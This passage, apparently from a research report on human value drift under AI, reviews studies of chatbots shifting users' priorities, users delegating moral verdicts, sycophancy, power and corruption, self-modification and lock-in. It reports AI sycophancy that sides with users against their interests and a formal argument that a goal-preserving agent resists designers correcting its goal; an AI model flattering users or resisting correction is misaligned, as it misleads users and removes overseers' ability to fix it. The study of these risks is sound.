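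A side experiment had a more lasting effect. Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot. It presented social media favourably to half of them and gave the rest a balanced account. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and about 60% of that shift remained three weeks later.

These results make it seem less likely that a company could change its users' politics by slipping arguments into small talk. They are less reassuring about questions that users raise themselves. Few people ask a chatbot about basic income, but many ask about their relationships, their work and how to live, so the AI doesn't have to bring up these subjects itself. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), 75% of the participants who had discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes later said they had followed its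 advice.

### A neutral partner that shifts priorities

An AI can change what people give weight to even when nobody has told it to persuade them. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to write advice for three strangers with real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city or stay where their partner preferred to live. Participants advised the first and third strangers without AI. For the second, 150 participants talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, and the other 50 read a fixed, AI-written summary of the considerations.

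The chatbots had instructions to act as a "thinking partner". They could help people reason, but they could not recommend anything, argue for any value or settle the dilemma.

After writing each piece of advice, participants read 19 short descriptions of people with different values and rated from 1 to 6 how much each person resembled them. The questionnaire comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, which sorts values into four broad groups. Openness to change ($O$) covers values such as independence, and self-enhancement ($E$) covers achievement and power. Both concern a person's own interests. Conservation ($C$) covers security and tradition, and self-transcendence ($T$) covers concern for other people and for nature. Both concern relations with others. To measure what people put first, rather than how generously they rate everything, the researchers subtracted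 each person's average rating from their scores. They then calculated a personal-focus score:

$$P = \frac{4O + 3E}{7} - \frac{5C + 5T}{10}.$$

The weights are the numbers of questions about each group, and a score of zero means that personal and social values count equally.

From the first dilemma to the second, the change in $P$ was 0.43 scale points higher among people who talked to ChatGPT than among people who read the summary. It was 0.38 points higher for Claude and 0.31 for Gemini. These differences were between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations. By the third dilemma, they had shrunk to between −0.06 and 0.08 scale points, and none was significant.

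Most of the shift came from people rating achievement and power as more important to them. Their absolute ratings of concern for others hardly changed, so they had not become noticeably less caring. For a few minutes, they gave their own advancement more weight relative to that concern.

These changes are about as large as those psychologists have produced in experiments designed to change people's priorities. Rahman and colleagues cite a review of 25 such experiments, which found small to medium effects, and a 30-minute exercise whose effects were still detectable after four weeks. A shift in priorities can therefore last longer than this one did, at least when an exercise is designed to produce it.

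It is unclear why the conversations had this effect. Rahman and colleagues point to earlier findings that language models tend to express the values of Western, individualistic societies. That would explain why three companies' models pushed people in the same direction, but the experiment did not test this explanation. The conversations also took about four minutes longer than reading the summary, so extra thinking time may have contributed. All three comparisons rely on the same 50 readers, so the agreement between the models is slightly weaker evidence than three independent results would be. Every dilemma set personal interests against social ones, and the shift might differ with other kinds of dilemma.

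The shared direction of the shifts would matter if they ever became lasting, as it does in asymmetric persuasion. Each person borrowed words and ideas from their own conversation, but the advice people wrote did not become detectably more alike, so a check for homogeneous writing would have missed the shift. Asking users to rate the AI would not have revealed it either, because their ratings did not predict how far their priorities moved.

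Even a shift that fades within half an hour could matter when an AI asks its principal what to do with the resources it has saved, since the two would probably settle that in conversation. If the conversation makes some of the principal's values more prominent, the answer may partly reflect the conversation. Rahman and colleagues raise a similar concern about systems that use a chatbot to find out what people value, and suggest measuring values before the conversation or again after a delay.

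### Letting the AI decide what is right

People in these experiments still made their own judgments, but some people ask an AI to judge for them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for such cases in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025.

The researchers could not see whether anyone's values had changed, because a chat log rarely shows what a person valued beforehand. They therefore measured potential, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could distort a person's judgment. They compare this to visiting a doctor, who controls the treatment and much of what the patient knows about it. This creates a potential for harm even if the doctor acts entirely in the patient's interest.

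A conversation has the potential to affect a user's values when the user hands over moral judgments to the AI. In mild cases, the user occasionally asks for the AI's opinion but keeps the final say. In moderate cases, the user regularly lets the AI decide what is right and wrong, and in severe cases, the user relies on it systematically. The researchers give "I only trust your ethical guidance" as an example of a severe statement.

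Two AI models sorted the 1.5 million conversations, and no person read them. A small model first removed those irrelevant to the question, such as requests for help with code. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. On a test set, over 95% of its ratings were within one level of the human rating. But the scale has only four levels, so many moderate cases could still have been rated severe, or the reverse, which makes the rates rough.

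According to Anthropic's summary of the research, about 1 in 2,100 conversations had severe potential for distorted value judgments, about 1 in 210 had moderate potential, and about 1 in 70 had mild potential. The severe rate is low, but a chatbot with a hundred million conversations a day would have about 48,000 with severe potential. Moderate or severe potential for distorted value judgments, beliefs or actions was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%.

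Users in these cases typically wanted a verdict. They asked "am I wrong" or whether a partner was being manipulative, and the AI called the partner toxic or told the user to leave. Users rarely pushed back. This differs from the hidden persuasion that Velez and colleagues tested, because the user raises the topic and asks for the AI's judgment.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for actual distortion and found none for value judgments in the main sample. This is weak evidence that it didn't happen, because their method relied on signs within the conversation, such as a user saying they regretted taking the AI's advice. A user whose values had changed would probably not feel that regret.

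Delegation also differs from drift. Someone who asks an AI to judge her brother may keep all her values but not use them. But over time, she might get worse at working out what she thinks, or adopt the AI's standards. The study looked at each conversation separately, so it could not show whether people change in these ways.

### What approval rewards

Users seem to like having an AI judge for them. Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted values, beliefs or actions got a higher share of thumbs up than average. Approval was well below average when users showed signs of having already made a distorted value judgment or acted in a distorted way, often because they regretted what they had done. But users who had adopted false beliefs still gave high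 ratings.

The comparison can't show that users liked these conversations because of the moral verdicts. People who rate conversations are not typical users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful answer. Experiments on sycophancy, an AI's tendency to flatter and agree with its users, give better evidence about the cause.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong in every case, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

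The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering chatbot or one more willing to disagree. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the flattering one were about one point more convinced that they had been right, and about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher and trusted it more. In the version published in *Science* in March 2026, which has three experiments and 2,405 participants, Cheng and colleagues report that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

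These results, too, are changed judgments about single quarrels. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, followed people for longer and found effects beyond a single case. After three weeks with a sycophantic AI, people were nearly as willing to take personal problems to it as to close friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their real social lives. When people could choose between styles of AI, most chose the sycophantic one, because it made them feel most understood.

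It is still unclear whether those users had come to value friendship less. They may have valued it as much as before but found their friends disappointing by comparison. But someone who takes her problems to an AI that always agrees hears fewer objections from people who know her, and such objections are one ordinary way people notice that their values are changing. Long use may also make the AI more agreeable. MIT's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* reports that features that let a model remember its user often made it more likely to mirror that user's views over long conversations.

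Users' approval can affect how companies train the next model. In one common method, a developer collects people's ratings of AI responses and trains a preference model to predict which response people would prefer. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce responses that the preference model scores highly. If people prefer to hear that they were right, the preference model can learn this, and the chatbot will then learn to tell them so.

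Sharma and colleagues tested whether a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers would encourage or discourage answers that take over a user's judgment. They wrote 360 prompts likely to elicit such answers and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce 32 answers to each. They then used the preference model to pick the best answer from larger and larger sets. The share of picked answers that took over the user's judgment did not change substantially as the sets grew, which suggests that the preference model neither rewarded nor discouraged them much.

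The preference model did not strongly favour answers that took over people's judgment, which is a better result than the thumbs-up data alone would suggest. But it did not reliably discourage such answers either, so a developer who wants an AI to leave moral judgments to its users would have to train for that separately. The test could have missed a small effect in either direction, because the prompts were artificial and the AI grader sometimes gave different grades to answers that seemed equivalent.

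The deeper problem is that a user gives a thumbs up when the conversation ends, before she sends the angry message or ends the friendship. If she regrets it a month later, she may never return to change her rating. An AI that learns only from immediate approval has a goal close to the real-time one that led the AI to convert Bob in Carroll and colleagues' model. If a user's values change so much that she never regrets anything, even a rating collected years later would be favourable.

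Chatbots won't necessarily become more flattering. Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined across generations of its models, and developers now train on much besides user ratings. But among conversations that users rated, moderate and severe potential for distortion became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether the AI had changed, the users had changed, or different people had started leaving ratings.

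### What a study of lasting drift would have to measure

Three studies each cover part of a possible route to value drift. Teng and colleagues found that a chatbot can move a moral verdict in a chosen direction, at least for a while. Rahman and colleagues found that a chatbot can shift people's priorities in a direction nobody chose. Sharma and colleagues found that some people ask AI to make moral judgments for them and tend to approve when it does. None of the studies could have found a lasting change in anyone's values, because Teng measured verdicts, Rahman measured priorities within a single session, and Sharma looked at separate conversations.

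To detect such a change, researchers could give people Schwartz's questionnaire repeatedly, preferably over years and never right after they talk to an AI. Researchers should also record what people do, such as how they spend their money and time, because people can describe their values in the same words while living by them less and less.

A comparison group of people who avoid AI for years would be hard to find. Teng and colleagues cite an estimate of 900 million weekly users for ChatGPT alone, so people who avoid AI are probably unusual in other ways too. Randomly assigning people to different kinds of AI, such as one that gives moral verdicts and one that asks questions, would be more practical. Ibrahim and colleagues did this with sycophancy for three weeks. Participants should also use AI for about the same amount of time, because otherwise a study could mistake the effects of familiarity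 for the effects of what the AI says. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. They found that several changes, such as how close people felt to the AI, came mainly from repeated use and not from whether the AI knew anything about them.

The study would also have to be large. By a standard formula, an experiment needs about $16/d^2$ people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $d$ standard deviations between them. That means 100 people per group for a difference of 0.4, about the size of the shift in priorities that Rahman and colleagues found, and 40,000 per group for a difference of 0.02. Drift could be far too slow for any existing experiment to detect and still add up to a great deal over generations.

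If a difference did appear, researchers would next take the AI away for some months. If people's values then returned to where they started, Elster's test would suggest that they had only been adapting to having the AI. Values that stayed changed could reflect either learning or corruption. To help tell these apart, researchers would need to have asked people at the start which changes they would welcome and which they would want to be warned about.

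## Power, unfamiliar situations and self-modification

The experiments on feeds and chatbots changed one product in people's lives and left the rest much the same. Advanced AI could change far more by giving people power on a scale nobody has had, putting them in situations that no moral tradition has dealt with, and eventually letting them edit their own minds.

Wei Dai compares people in this position to machine learning systems under distributional shift, when they face situations unlike those in which they learned. A program that learns to estimate house prices from sales in one town may do well there. If asked to price a castle, it will still produce a figure, but the figure may be close to meaningless. Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be free of this problem. People learned how much fairness, loyalty and ambition matter in lives where everyone dies, depends on others and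 controls few resources. An aligned AI could change these conditions faster than people's moral development can follow. Their values might then no longer apply, or might lead to essentially random judgments.

The speed of change matters because people can get used to new conditions one at a time. Suppose a woman's moral judgment is reliable only while 20 conditions of ordinary life all hold, and a burst of new technology has an independent 5% chance of upsetting each one. The chance that all 20 still hold afterward is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. If one condition changes per decade, she and her neighbours can notice that an old intuition has become unreliable, but if several change in a year, they may not be able to tell which intuitions to stop trusting.

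### What the analogy adds

Rohin Shah agreed that people's quick moral intuitions would be "horribly wrong" outside their current environments, but he was less sure that explicit reasoning would fail too. Explicit reasoning has worked well in conditions far from those in which humans evolved, while image-labelling programs fail on pictures almost identical to their training images. Human reasoning therefore seems to generalize much better than the analogy with these programs suggests.

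Dai replied that explicit reasoning is often wrong in the short or medium run. Given enough time and friendly people to discuss things with, Dai thought it might eventually reach correct judgments, but perhaps only for the small fraction of people who are especially good at it. Shah's historical evidence is also stronger for practical reasoning than for reasoning about values. People who moved from foraging bands to cities learned to feed themselves and build sewers, and could see when they had failed. It is harder to check whether the move harmed their values, and the move took thousands of years.

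Dai asked whether anyone in machine learning had tried the kind of cross-check people get by comparing their intuitions with their reasoning. Shah said that images that fool one deep network tend to fool networks with other designs too, so combining several mostly doesn't help. Methods that work quite differently, such as comparing a new image with the most similar known ones, seemed more robust. Dai thought that even when a disagreement between intuition and reasoning alerts people to a problem, it is unclear what they can safely decide while still confused.

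Paul Christiano accepted that some situations make people behave badly by standards they would endorse, and asked what else there was to the analogy with security flaws in machine learning. The details of the problem and the available solutions looked quite different to him in the two cases. Dai answered that the analogy had changed his estimate of how common the failures are. He had thought people had the equivalent of software bugs, which appear in rare cases. He now thought that people probably behave sensibly only in "a small, hard to define region" of possible situations, surrounded by a lot of bad behaviour.

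Engineers can look for rare bugs and fix them one by one, but if the safe region is small, a cautious society should avoid leaving it until people understand much more. Neither Dai nor Christiano had a way to measure the region, and the analogy doesn't provide one. Engineers can check the house-price program's estimate against what a buyer pays, but there is no such check for a person's values, so calling them wrong in a new situation requires one of the disputed standards for judging a change of values.

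### Does power corrupt or reveal?

Sudden power is one of the situations Dai worries about most. *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025), his list of AI risks that he has tried to explain to others, includes it under distributional shift as "Power corrupts (or reveals)". Control of future space colonies or vast virtual environments, for example, might corrupt human values or reveal "a dismaying true nature".

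Suppose an AI gives a generous man control of a colony and he becomes a tyrant. If the power corrupted him, his earlier self would have rejected the tyrant's values on reflection, so $r$ falls in the multiplication model. If the power only revealed values he already had, he would always have chosen tyranny on reflection, given the chance, so $r$ stays at 1 by his own standard. The colonists suffer equally in both cases, but protecting his original values would help them only if those values were good. The analogy also suggests that nothing he valued before may have determined how he would treat people who could not refuse him.

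A commenter on *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* thinks it is more important to stop a few people from becoming overlords, and argues that any government that prevented this could also stop people from wasting resources in space. Preventing overlords would help whether power corrupts people or reveals the values they already had, but the proposal assumes that those who design the government have not yet gained such power.

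The behaviour of real rulers can't easily show which of these explanations is right, because people who gain power are unusual to begin with. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, suggests that the people likely to become dictators are more sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative and psychopathic than average. A cruel dictator may therefore have been cruel before gaining power. MacAskill also suggests that power may affect values, because dictators never have to defend their moral views against people who disagree.

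Experiments can separate these explanations better by assigning power at random. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) had people play games for real money in which leaders decided their own and their followers' earnings. The researchers varied how many followers a leader had and how freely the leader could choose. Leaders could help the group or make antisocial choices that raised their own earnings but reduced the group's total.

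In Bendahan and colleagues' first study, with 478 participants, having more followers and more freedom each made leaders more corrupt. Their second study, with 240 participants, followed leaders over time. Corruption was highest among powerful leaders with high testosterone. Honest people made fewer antisocial choices at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power. This is some evidence against the simplest version of "reveals", in which power merely lets dishonest people act as they always wanted to. But the games measured behaviour, and an honest person who gives in to a new temptation may still have the same values.

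Real office can have a different effect. In *Effect of holding office on the behavior of politicians*, Enemark, Gibson and colleagues (2016) compared Zambian politicians who had narrowly won or lost an election. Luck decides many close elections, so the two groups should have been similar beforehand. In behavioural games, the winners followed the norm of reciprocity (repaying others in kind) more closely. This could make them more trustworthy partners, but also more dependable at returning favours to cronies.

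The evidence is weaker from experiments that only make people feel powerful, usually by asking them to recall a time when they had power over someone. A well-known 2006 paper reported that feeling powerful makes people worse at taking other people's perspectives. FORRT's replication database entry *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* lists one attempt to repeat the finding, which failed. In two of the three preregistered studies in *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?*, the usual methods didn't make participants feel significantly more powerful. *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Burgmer & Englich (2012)* suggests that feeling powerful has little or no effect on how well people play golf and darts, contrary to an earlier claim that it helps greatly.

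Some of these failures are disputed. Mayiwar and Lai (2019), in *Replication of Study 1 in "Differentiating Social and Personal Power"*, repeated an experiment with 295 people instead of the original 113 and reproduced only part of its results. Members of the original team replied in *Social and Personal Power* that the new data largely supported them. Lammers and colleagues found that the effect of recalling power on confidence, disobedience and unethical behaviour depends on how easily the memory comes to mind. This may explain why some replications fail, but it also makes the theory harder to refute.

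The finding closest to moral corruption is in *Power Increases Hypocrisy* (2010), which reports that powerful participants condemned cheating more than powerless ones did but also cheated more. Participants who held power illegitimately instead judged themselves more strictly than they judged others. Diederik Stapel, a co-author, fabricated data in many other studies, although the lead author says that the investigating committee cleared this one. The result needs independent replication before anyone relies on it heavily.

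Some psychologists now reject a general rule that power corrupts. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes theories on which power can either increase or decrease moral behaviour. *Out of Control!?* cites evidence that power amplifies dispositions people already have. In one study it reviews, power made people more antisocial when they were thinking of themselves as individuals than when thinking of themselves as members of a group. These findings are closer to the idea that power reveals existing dispositions than to the idea that it corrupts, although what power brings out seems to depend partly on what the person is thinking about.

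The randomized games are decent evidence that power can make people act more selfishly, but nothing here shows that it lastingly changes what they value. It is also unsafe to extrapolate from a leader with a few followers to the owner of a galaxy, because owning a galaxy is far outside the conditions researchers studied.

### Changing a mind on purpose

Power changes people without their choosing it, but people can also change themselves deliberately. MacAskill notes that they already alter their preferences in clumsy ways, by changing their friends or what they read and watch, or by meditating or taking drugs. More precise methods are still speculative.

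| Route | What exists now | What is conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | Drugs that change moods and urges, often with unwanted effects | A drug that installs a chosen value |
| Brain interfaces | Implants that reduce tremors or let paralysed people move a cursor | An implant that rewrites preferences |
| Genetic engineering | Gene editing to treat some blood diseases | Choosing the values of one's children |
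| Edited digital minds | Changing the internal activity of AI models | Copying a person into software and editing the copy |

Existing methods of changing what people want are crude. Some drugs for Parkinson's disease, prescribed to help patients move, can also make them gamble compulsively. Nobody chose this urge, though it is a poor example of permanent drift because it usually fades after the doctor lowers the dose.

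Digital minds would probably be the easiest to edit, because their beliefs and preferences would be stored as numbers. Kirk and colleagues made Llama's manner warmer or colder in roughly this way, by altering its internal activity. Nobody has copied a human mind into software, and biological brains are much harder to inspect.

### Why a rational agent would refuse

An agent with a fixed goal, such as the paperclip maximizer, has a strong reason to protect that goal, because it judges any change by the goal it has now. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, allows a few exceptions. For instance, an agent might give itself a real desire for revenge and show this to its rivals, because a threat it wants to carry out deters them better.

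Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when this argument holds. In their model, an agent can replace its own goal at every step, as well as acting on the world. Its current goal is a function $u_t$ that scores what happens at each step from 0 to 1, and $u_{k+1}$ is the goal it will have after step $k$. They compare three ways of valuing a plan:

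$$
\begin{aligned}
V_{\text{hedonistic}} &= \mathbb{E}_{\text{same}}\left[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_{k+1}(h_k)\right] \\
V_{\text{ignorant}} &= \mathbb{E}_{\text{same}}\left[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_t(h_k)\right] \\
V_{\text{realistic}} &= \mathbb{E}_{\text{changed}}\left[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_t(h_k)\right]
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $h_k$ is everything that has happened up to step $k$, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. The expectation marked "same" assumes that the agent will keep acting as planned even if it changes its goal. The one marked "changed" is based on how the altered agent would act.

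Everitt and colleagues use the example of a chess program that finds a command for replacing its goal with one that scores every outcome as 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the program wins 60% of its games now but would win only 5% after the change, because it would no longer care which moves it made. The three agents would then expect these average scores per game:

| Agent | Score if it keeps its goal | Score if it changes its goal | Choice |
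|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.60 | 1.00 | Changes it |
| Ignorant | 0.60 | 0.60 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 0.60 | 0.05 | Keeps it |

The hedonistic agent makes the change because it judges each future moment by the goal it will have then. The ignorant agent sees nothing to gain or lose from the change, so it might damage itself by accident. Only the realistic agent both foresees the effect of the change and judges it by its current goal.

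Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent that starts out choosing optimally will only make changes to itself that do no harm by its original goal. If a new way of choosing would lead to worse actions in a situation the agent might meet, the agent does better by keeping its old way, so it never picks the new one. Its next self therefore also chooses optimally by the original goal, and the same reasoning applies at every later step. The agent can still make harmless improvements, such as running faster.

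The proof assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do. It shows only that the agent keeps its initial goal, which may be a bad one. A realistic agent will resist designers who try to correct a mistake in its goal. If it is supposed to improve its goal by learning, it will want to turn itself into an agent that no longer learns.

People often fail both of the conditions that protect a realistic agent. Like the ignorant agent, someone who takes a job in a ruthless firm for the salary may not foresee that ten years there could change what they admire. Someone who does foresee it may reason, like the hedonistic agent, that they will be happy once they have changed. *Instrumental convergence*, an encyclopedia article on goals that almost any agent would pursue, gives another explanation of why people sometimes seem happy to let their values drift: their goals can be inconsistent,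 or unknown even to themselves.

This can be rational, since people who are still working out what they want may welcome a change that helps them do so. But it leaves them without the realistic agent's defence, because they have to judge each change by values that are incomplete and that the previous change may have altered.

### Gandhi and the pills

A thought experiment about the pacifist Mohandas Gandhi shows how a series of acceptable changes can add up to an unacceptable one. Like the realistic agent, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he can predict that he would then kill people. Scott Alexander's essay *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* adds an offer of $1 million to take a different pill, which would make him only 1% less reluctant to murder. Gandhi accepts, because he would still be very unlikely to hurt anyone and could give the money to charity,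 and he then receives the same offer again.

Suppose the original Gandhi decides that five pills are the most he can safely take. He would earn $5 million and keep 95% of his reluctance to kill. But 95%-Gandhi decides whether to take the sixth pill, and he cares a little less about pacifism and thinks that 90% would be fine. If each Gandhi is willing to go five points below his own level, then after 20 rounds of five pills he has $100 million and no reluctance left. The original Gandhi would have rejected this result at any price, even though each Gandhi approved of the next step.

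If the original Gandhi foresees all this, he should refuse even the first pill, as a realistic agent would. He would give up $5 million he could have taken at little risk. He can do better if he can bind his later selves. Alexander suggests he swear an oath to stop after five pills, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. Alexander calls such a limit a Schelling fence, after the economist Thomas Schelling's idea that people can settle on a fairly arbitrary point because it stands out.

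The oath or the friend changes what 95%-Gandhi gains from the sixth pill but not what he wants. He may still be eager to set his own fence at 90%. The threat works only if he values the possessions more than the five further pills he now wants, and if the pills haven't made him indifferent to those possessions. The friend can also carry it out only once, because if Gandhi takes the sixth pill anyway, the friend destroys the possessions and has nothing left to threaten the next Gandhi with.

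A precommitment has drawbacks even if Gandhi never breaks it. He needs a friend who will neither give in to him nor destroy his things by mistake, and he gives up the right to change his mind for good reasons. If 95%-Gandhi learned that the pills wear off after a week, or that the next $1 million could stop an epidemic, the original Gandhi might have wanted him to keep taking pills. The friend would have to judge whether he had changed his mind because of new information or because his values had changed, much as the Russian nobleman's wife had to.

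Real changes are also harder to set limits on than the pills, which come with exact labels. Nobody knows how much a year of great power or a new brain implant would change a person's values, so a principal could cross the equivalent of the 95% line without noticing.

### When a change becomes permanent

Today a bad change of values seldom lasts many generations, because the person who made it dies and their children grow up differently. MacAskill argues that advanced AI could remove this limit by letting people choose their beliefs and preferences precisely, and that some would choose to fix them forever. A religious zealot might adopt a certainty that no evidence could shake, or a party member might prove their loyalty by making it irrevocable. Ordinary people might face strong social pressure to make themselves permanently unable to accept a view their community finds abhorrent.

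A preference can also become entrenched without anyone planning to make it permanent. MacAskill's example is a person who chooses to want to obey a religious teacher, and also to want to keep that preference. From then on, they have a realistic agent's reason to refuse any change. They would refuse just as firmly whether they had made the choice carelessly, during a short period of enthusiasm, or after a century of thought.

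Self-modification matters more if the people who modify themselves also stay in power. According to Forethought's essay, medical technology or digital copying could let them live indefinitely, or they could design successors who share their values exactly. In a dictatorship that lasted this way, the population might have been designed to endorse the leader sincerely, so the regime would need little surveillance.

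*AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, argues that artificial general intelligence could make extreme forms of lock-in technologically feasible. The paper counts a feature of the long-run future as locked in if it was very uncertain before some moment and much less uncertain afterwards. Values can therefore keep changing after lock-in, as long as they stay within a much narrower range than before.

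MacAskill adds that a group can reach lock-in without having the means at the start. Suppose rulers can secure their power for 10 years, use that time to secure it for another 20, then another 40, and so on. With invented numbers, suppose their chance of losing power is 10% in the opening period and halves in each period after that. Their chance of never losing it is

$$0.9 \times 0.95 \times 0.975 \times \dots \approx 0.81.$$

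If the risk instead stays at 10% per period, they will almost certainly fall eventually, but they have about a 35% chance of lasting ten periods, or more than 10,000 years. The result depends on their ability to make each period twice as long as the one before, which no government has ever shown to be possible. But past governments did not have AI, so their failures don't prove that it is impossible.

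A group could also stop drift by making its values permanent. If the group's influence loses 2% of its remaining worth per generation, freezing its values after five generations would preserve about 90% of the original worth, provided the group already knew what it wanted. People who hold flexible influence do not yet know what they want, and if they fix their values after a period of corruption, they may lose the ability to recover.

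MacAskill is not confident that any of this will happen, and people might decide against making their beliefs unshakeable. Someone who wanted to keep learning would have good reason to refuse, and a society that prized open-mindedness might treat such modifications as shameful. These restraints depend on people still holding those values when the technology arrives. People who keep their open-mindedness can still give it up later, and once they do, they may never want it back.

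### Slow change

Christiano's answer is to change people slowly, however fast technology advances. He thinks explosive economic growth is likely within 50 to 100 years or sooner, but expects many of the humans alive today to go on living in familiar ways. Nobody has to make a human much smarter just because it is possible. He most trusts familiar kinds of moral change, in which people think and talk together, adjust their norms, make small changes to their nature and raise new generations. People could "very gingerly remove or change" what they dislike or fear in themselves, piece by piece.

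He doesn't claim that this would be the most enjoyable way to live. The best life might involve altered minds or virtual worlds that no one yet understands. But he thinks people "still have a job to do", which is to work out what the long-run future should contain, and that they should not become disoriented while doing it. This is part of his wider plan for slow deliberation.

Small steps are not enough by themselves, since Gandhi's pills were small steps too. Each pill made Gandhi more willing to take the next, and nothing in between made him reconsider. Christiano wants people to study moral philosophy, political philosophy and psychology at every stage, and to grow more confident that the process is going well before they continue. But if the people studying have changed too, they may approve the next step for the same reason 95%-Gandhi did. Slow change gives people more time to notice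 a mistake, and it helps most when they can still undo what they did or consult someone who didn't take part.

It may also be hard for people to modify themselves slowly when others do not. Christiano worries that if two people try to influence each other while they think, each has a reason to become smarter faster, either to manipulate the other or to avoid being manipulated. People who modify themselves quickly could gain an advantage over those who wait. The cautious ones would then have to accept the risk of losing influence or speed up and risk changing their values.

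## Estimates of how much value drift could cost

How much influence a cautious group should give up to protect its values depends on how much it stands to lose if those values drift. Few people have tried to put a number on that loss. Christiano and Dai did so in 2018, in comments on a post in which Christiano defined alignment by an AI's motives alone. Dai thought this definition pushed aside some urgent problems, such as helping people understand their values and defend them against manipulation. Christiano agreed that value drift was a real problem but ranked misalignment above it for reasons he called "entirely quantitative".

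### The 2018 figures

Christiano put the chance that AI would be solidly superhuman within 20 subjective years at more than one third. Subjective years presumably measure how much thinking gets done, so many of them could fit into one calendar year once machines do most of it. If such AI arrived in that time, he expected misalignment to destroy about 20% of the future's value. The expected loss is then

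$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{3} \times 20\%}{20} \approx 0.33\% \text{ per year},$$

which he gave as 0.3%. He guessed that other work on how society's values develop would be about ten times less cost-effective than work on alignment.

Dai thought well-motivated AI corrupting human values was about as dangerous as badly motivated AI, and he put each risk above 20% if superhuman AI arrived in that period. His figures are chances of catastrophe and Christiano's is a share of value, but they can be compared because a 20% chance of losing everything is the same expected loss as losing a fifth for certain. On that comparison, they roughly agreed about misalignment but disagreed about drift.

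Dai understood Christiano to mean that the loss from drift would be a tenth of 20%, or 2%. Christiano replied that his factor of ten compared the usefulness of extra work, not the value at risk. A large problem can still be a poor use of a researcher's time if nobody knows how to make progress on it. The 2% is therefore Dai's inference, and Christiano never gave a figure for the whole loss.

These estimates were rough judgments, and neither man derived his from data. When Dai said he wasn't sure how to argue for his estimate, Christiano answered that there should be some positive argument for a risk this large. Christiano then wrote one himself, though it did not fully persuade him.

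### Christiano's case for worry

The argument has five steps:

1. Human values may be very sensitive to people's surroundings, and the change within one generation might be enough to halve the value of the future.
2. AI may speed up the changes that cause drift far more than it speeds up our understanding of how to prevent drift. Christiano thought this perhaps 50% likely.
3. How well people prevent drift may depend heavily on how well they understand it.
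4. Several generations' worth of change may take place before new research makes today's understanding obsolete.
5. Today's understanding may be poor, and a much better one may be achievable.

A 50% chance of a 50% loss is an expected loss of 25%. Christiano gave no numbers for the four remaining claims (that values are this sensitive, and steps three to five). To bring the expected loss down to 2%, their joint probability must be $0.02 / 0.25 = 8\%$, or about 53% each if they are independent and equally likely. Someone who gives each claim a 50% chance will therefore end up close to 2%. Dai's 20% requires a joint probability of 80%, or about 95% for each claim.

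The expected loss is larger if drift continues for longer. If each of three generations halves what is left, the loss is 87.5%, and a 50% chance of that gives an expected loss of about 44%. Reaching Dai's figure then requires a probability of only about 82% for each claim. The claims are also probably not independent. If drift is hard to understand, AI may also be slow to help with it, so steps two and four could easily be true together. Christiano called the argument "kind of conjunctive" and wanted to explore several others like it, which might add to the total.

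Multiplying all five steps also confuses the expected loss from drift with the part of that loss research could prevent. Steps three and five concern only the part research could prevent. If values are fragile and nobody can learn to protect them, the whole loss occurs even though research could prevent none of it. If each of the four remaining claims again has a 50% chance of being true, the expected loss from one generation's drift is about 6%, and research could prevent about 1.6%. Dai's 20% refers to the whole loss, so the comparable figure is the 6%.

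Christiano thought that making AI relatively better at philosophy and long-term thinking might remedy step two. He thought reasonable approaches included research on debate between AI systems and on factored cognition, which breaks a hard question into small pieces.

### Can careful people already prevent drift?

Christiano doubted his own argument partly because people who care about drift may already know roughly how to avoid it, if someone solves alignment. They could keep their own thinking separate from the competition their AI systems conduct for them, if necessary by living in isolation until they are ready to take control of their resources. Dai had pointed out problems with such schemes, but Christiano did not think those problems were likely enough to change his estimate.

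Shah was also optimistic because he expected it to be easy to get a well-motivated AI to realize that it should help people understand their values and should avoid irreversible, high-impact actions until they do. Dai agreed that the AI would realize this but thought that helping would be much harder. He also asked how an AI could tell which actions are irreversible in the relevant sense before it knows what its principal values.

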